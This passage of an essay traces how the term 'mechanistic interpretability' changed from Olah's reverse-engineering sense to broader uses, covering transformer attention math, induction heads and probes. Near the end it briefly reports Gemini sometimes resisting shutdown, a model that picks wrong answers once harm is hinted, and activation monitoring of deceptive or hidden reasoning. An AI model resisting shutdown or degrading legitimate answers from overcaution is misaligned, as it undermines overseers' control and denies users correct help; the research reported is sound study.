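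Requiring causality alone would not have made the distinction Olah wanted, either. A saliency map shows how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is causal information of a kind, but it omits the steps between the pixel and the score. Saphra and Wiegreffe's definition excludes saliency maps because it requires an account of those steps, which Olah also hoped to read from the weights.

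The two explanations can both be true. Olah needed a name to distinguish the work from saliency maps, and the everyday sense of "mechanism", which includes causes, explains his choice of word. Saphra and Wiegreffe evidently see no conflict, since they also report Olah's explanation. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that he borrowed a technical concept from philosophy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterises the field by its search for "the mechanisms by which a model works", but a later definition like this describes current research and can't establish what Olah had in mind around 2018.

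Filan's "mechanistic transparency" is a possible source for the phrase. In the 2021 interview, right after using the phrase, Olah added that "some people would call it transparency". But he named nobody, and Filan was not the only person in AI safety who used that word.

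## How the meaning widened after the move to Anthropic

In December 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, began a second series of articles, the Transformer Circuits thread, about language models instead of vision models. The first article was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". Olah had probably explained the term a few months earlier in the 80,000 Hours interview, but more loosely.

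Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning "complicated binaries" (compiled programs) back into human-readable source code. They presented their work as the successor to the Distill articles and wrote that nobody had yet tried anything comparable on language models. The comparison with software stayed almost the same in the move from vision to language models, but the method of reading weights changed more.

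### Reading the weights of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The transformer, the network design behind these models, keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention heads, which have no counterpart in GoogLeNet, copy information from one token's list to another's. At token $i$, a head adds

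$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list for token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are grids of weights that determine what the head copies. Two other grids, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the shares:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,x\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. An attention head uses one set of weights to determine where it takes information from and another to determine what it copies.

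Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest possible model, which has no layers at all. One grid, $W_E$, turns a token into a list of numbers, and another, $W_U$, turns the list into a score for every possible next token:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The product is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It can only store which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds two more tables for each head. The first, $W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E$, gives the scores for how much one token attends to another, and the second, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, gives the effect of that attention on the next token. Together they encode rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely".

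These tables link words to words, unlike the grids of weights in GoogLeNet, so researchers can read them without first working out what any neuron responds to. Multiplying weights together is also safer than it was in GoogLeNet, because layers in a transformer pass information through a plain sum. The analysis omits only a rescaling step and some constants.

The group's models were much simpler than large language models of the time, such as GPT-3. They had at most two layers and contained only attention heads, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with layers of neurons called MLP layers. The group had made much less progress on MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work.

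The researchers found induction heads in the two-layer models, which continue a sequence such as "ABABA" with "B". A head in the first layer records which token came before each token. A head in the second layer then attends to tokens whose record matches the current token, "A", and raises the score of the token it finds there, "B". One layer is not enough because the second head needs the first head's records.

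The following June Olah explained why these small models had been comparatively easy. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched the parts of a program to the parts of a network:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

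A line of code such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for, so a reverse engineer has to divide the program's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Researchers can skip the equivalent step in attention-only transformers, much as one can sometimes describe a function by its arguments and result alone. They can't skip it in most networks, and polysemantic neurons make the division harder. Olah thought that finding understandable neurons was arguably the central task.

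The essay also distinguishes reverse engineering from saliency maps on more principled grounds than Olah's story about the skeptical colleague does. A network has too many possible inputs to check them all. Saliency maps avoid this problem by describing what happens near one input, while reverse engineering avoids it by studying the weights, which are finite in number and determine the output for every input.

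Olah still wanted to find algorithms. But if the central task is to divide activations into meaningful pieces, a researcher can spend years studying only activations and reasonably call that work mechanistic interpretability. This probably helped widen the term's meaning.

### The original sense in other hands

Neel Nanda, one of Elhage's co-authors, repeated the definition in his 2022 guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. He described the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", and interpretability in general as the wider study of why AI systems do what they do.

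In November 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a study of how a language model completes a sentence that mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers wrote that work in mechanistic interpretability aims to "discover, understand, and verify the algorithms that model ...". In January 2023, Nanda and others published a paper on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to do well on new ones. They defined mechanistic interpretability as "reverse-engineering learned behaviors into their individual components".

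Both papers use the term in its original sense but apply it to one behavior at a time, while Olah had wanted methods that could plausibly explain a whole network. The grokking paper's definition also no longer mentions weights.

Some later work kept the aim of explaining a whole network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps "as explicit as pseudocode". But this left open what counts as reaching it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues accepted the reverse-engineering definition but complained that the notion of a mechanistic interpretation was "often ad-hoc", and they proposed formal axioms for it.

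### Four meanings and two communities

By October 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of the term:

1. **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
3. **Narrow cultural:** any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
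4. **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The original sense is close to the narrow technical meaning but stricter, because an explanation must give an algorithm, which researchers expect to find in the weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a proposal that is stricter in another way because it requires a complete causal path from input to output. They say it would exclude most early work, including induction heads, since someone would still have to explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Nanda, however, lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit. So even people who agree that an explanation should be end-to-end can disagree about whether a given one is.

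The broad technical meaning grew out of the definition itself. The definition used at a 2024 workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, still referred to reverse engineering algorithms, but "often by examining the weights and activations of neural networks". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this wording doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, and that many researchers took it to cover any inspection of a model's insides. They think this broadening may have been inevitable, since reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it.

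They trace the cultural meanings to the history of two groups. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analyzing the insides of language models since at least 2016. They held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main NLP conference added a track for such work in 2020. Olah's group came from computer vision, where reading circuits from weights was new. When the group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field that already had similar goals and methods.

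Many of the people who followed came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. By November 2022 they formed a recognizable group. That month the AI company Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, an overview of discussions among researchers there and at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers often didn't know about this work.

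When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers ignored older work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since they list their own earlier papers among the NLP work, but they support the complaint with specific cases. Reading lists in guides to the field often began with papers from 2021 or 2022. In his guide, Nanda credited activation patching, a method of swapping activations between runs of a model, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

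They also credit the newcomers with bringing energy and students, and with making interpretability as a whole newly popular. Charities gave millions of dollars in grants for such research. They note that mechanistic interpretability was attractive to work on, since students need advisors and funders need grant recipients. Many NLP researchers then adopted the label too, which produced its broad cultural meaning.

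The money and interest explain why people who had the complaint began using the name anyway. They don't answer the complaint, because they don't make a rediscovered method new.

### Sorting four pieces of research

Four examples show how much depends on the meaning chosen. Induction heads and saliency maps are familiar by now. The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones:

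$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use it. NLP researchers learned to be careful with probes because, with poor experimental design, many seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem in some saliency methods.

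The fourth is ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts in a language model. Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find which activations mattered when the model recalled a fact, then changed weights there to make the model give a different answer.

| | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
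| Linear probe | No, unless an intervention backs it up | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Yes |
| Saliency map | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| ROME | Yes, for the search | Yes | No, according to Nanda | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as their own example of the narrow technical meaning, and they report Nanda's judgment of ROME. The other entries apply their definitions. A saliency map is a doubtful case under the broad technical meaning, because computing it uses all the model's weights but the result describes only pixels.

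Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to the ROME paper, yet placed ROME itself outside the field. A technical definition would not easily produce that result. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that the label had come to depend on who did the work rather than on the methods used. Linear probes also fit this reading. Under the narrow cultural meaning, the same classifier may or may not count as mechanistic interpretability, depending on whether the researchers behind it entered the field through AI safety or through NLP conferences.

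### The return of gradients

Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the community "has even abandoned the early definitional goal of distinguishing MI from saliency", since methods based on derivatives are back in use. One example is attribution patching. Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation that a researcher wants to swap. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once from derivatives:

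$$\Delta S \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Here $S$ is the output of interest, $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ is its replacement. If $a'$ is zero, the estimated drop in $S$ is $a\,\partial S/\partial a$. Olah and his co-authors used this formula in 2018 to measure a neuron's contribution to a label.

"Abandoned" is therefore a little strong, but the borrowing has since gone further. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens in the October *Circuits Updates*. The lens averages derivatives over many positions in a text to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Their version also uses layerwise relevance propagation, which other researchers introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel.

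### Usage since 2024

Olah has noticed, and perhaps accepted, the wider use. In one of the 2024 posts about the name, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he wrote that it had since become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things".

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explicitly defined the broad sense in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as "using model internals to understand or explain behavior", while acknowledging that the field had no consensus. Under this definition, "mechanistic" means only that the work concerns weights and activations. It no longer requires recovering an algorithm from the weights, as the original sense did, so a linear probe qualifies if it helps explain a model's behavior.

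The definition still excludes some methods. When the team wanted to know why Google's model Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning, changed the prompt, and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They would call this black-box interpretability, because it explained the behavior without using the internals. The definition also excludes steering a model by altering its activations, because that uses the internals for control rather than understanding. The team wanted to do all of these things, and they said that in a strictly technical sense they were giving up on complete reverse engineering.

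A 2026 forum post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, warns newcomers that the term's meaning has changed. Its author writes that people now call the original sense "ambitious mech interp" and used to call the broad sense "transparency techniques". The author considers the change reasonable but thinks it can mislead. If an older text predicts that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive AI, its writer may have meant full reverse engineering rather than a probe.

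One commenter asked whether people really apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and said that doing so would be "perverse". The commenter would reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of mechanisms, such as Olah's curve detectors, and call other work on weights and activations "interpretability". They would use "ambitious" only for explanations that cover every step from input to output. Another person replied "Yep" and linked to the posters from the ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The posters can show what the workshop accepts under that name, but not how each author would define it.

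The objection is fair as a matter of plain English, and the broad sense makes old claims harder to interpret, but the commenter's proposal comes late. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the existing name and has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities. A group that diverse is unlikely to give up the name over wording.

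Some work at Anthropic has stayed close to the original aim. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers when a user hints at a harmful purpose. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% once they added such a hint. They traced the drop to features that detect harm, which interact with a refusal feature and lower the correct answer's attention score, so the heads that normally select that answer no longer do. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. They thus explained the behavior by a mechanism and tested it with an intervention, and the mechanism involves the same attention scores that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. However, the work covers only one behavior of one model, and its units are features that a separately trained model extracted from the activations.

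Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" and now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In the opening, Lindsey calls both the old and the new work just "interpretability". One new priority is to monitor models through their activations, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Under Google DeepMind's definition, such monitoring counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it also helps to explain what the model does.
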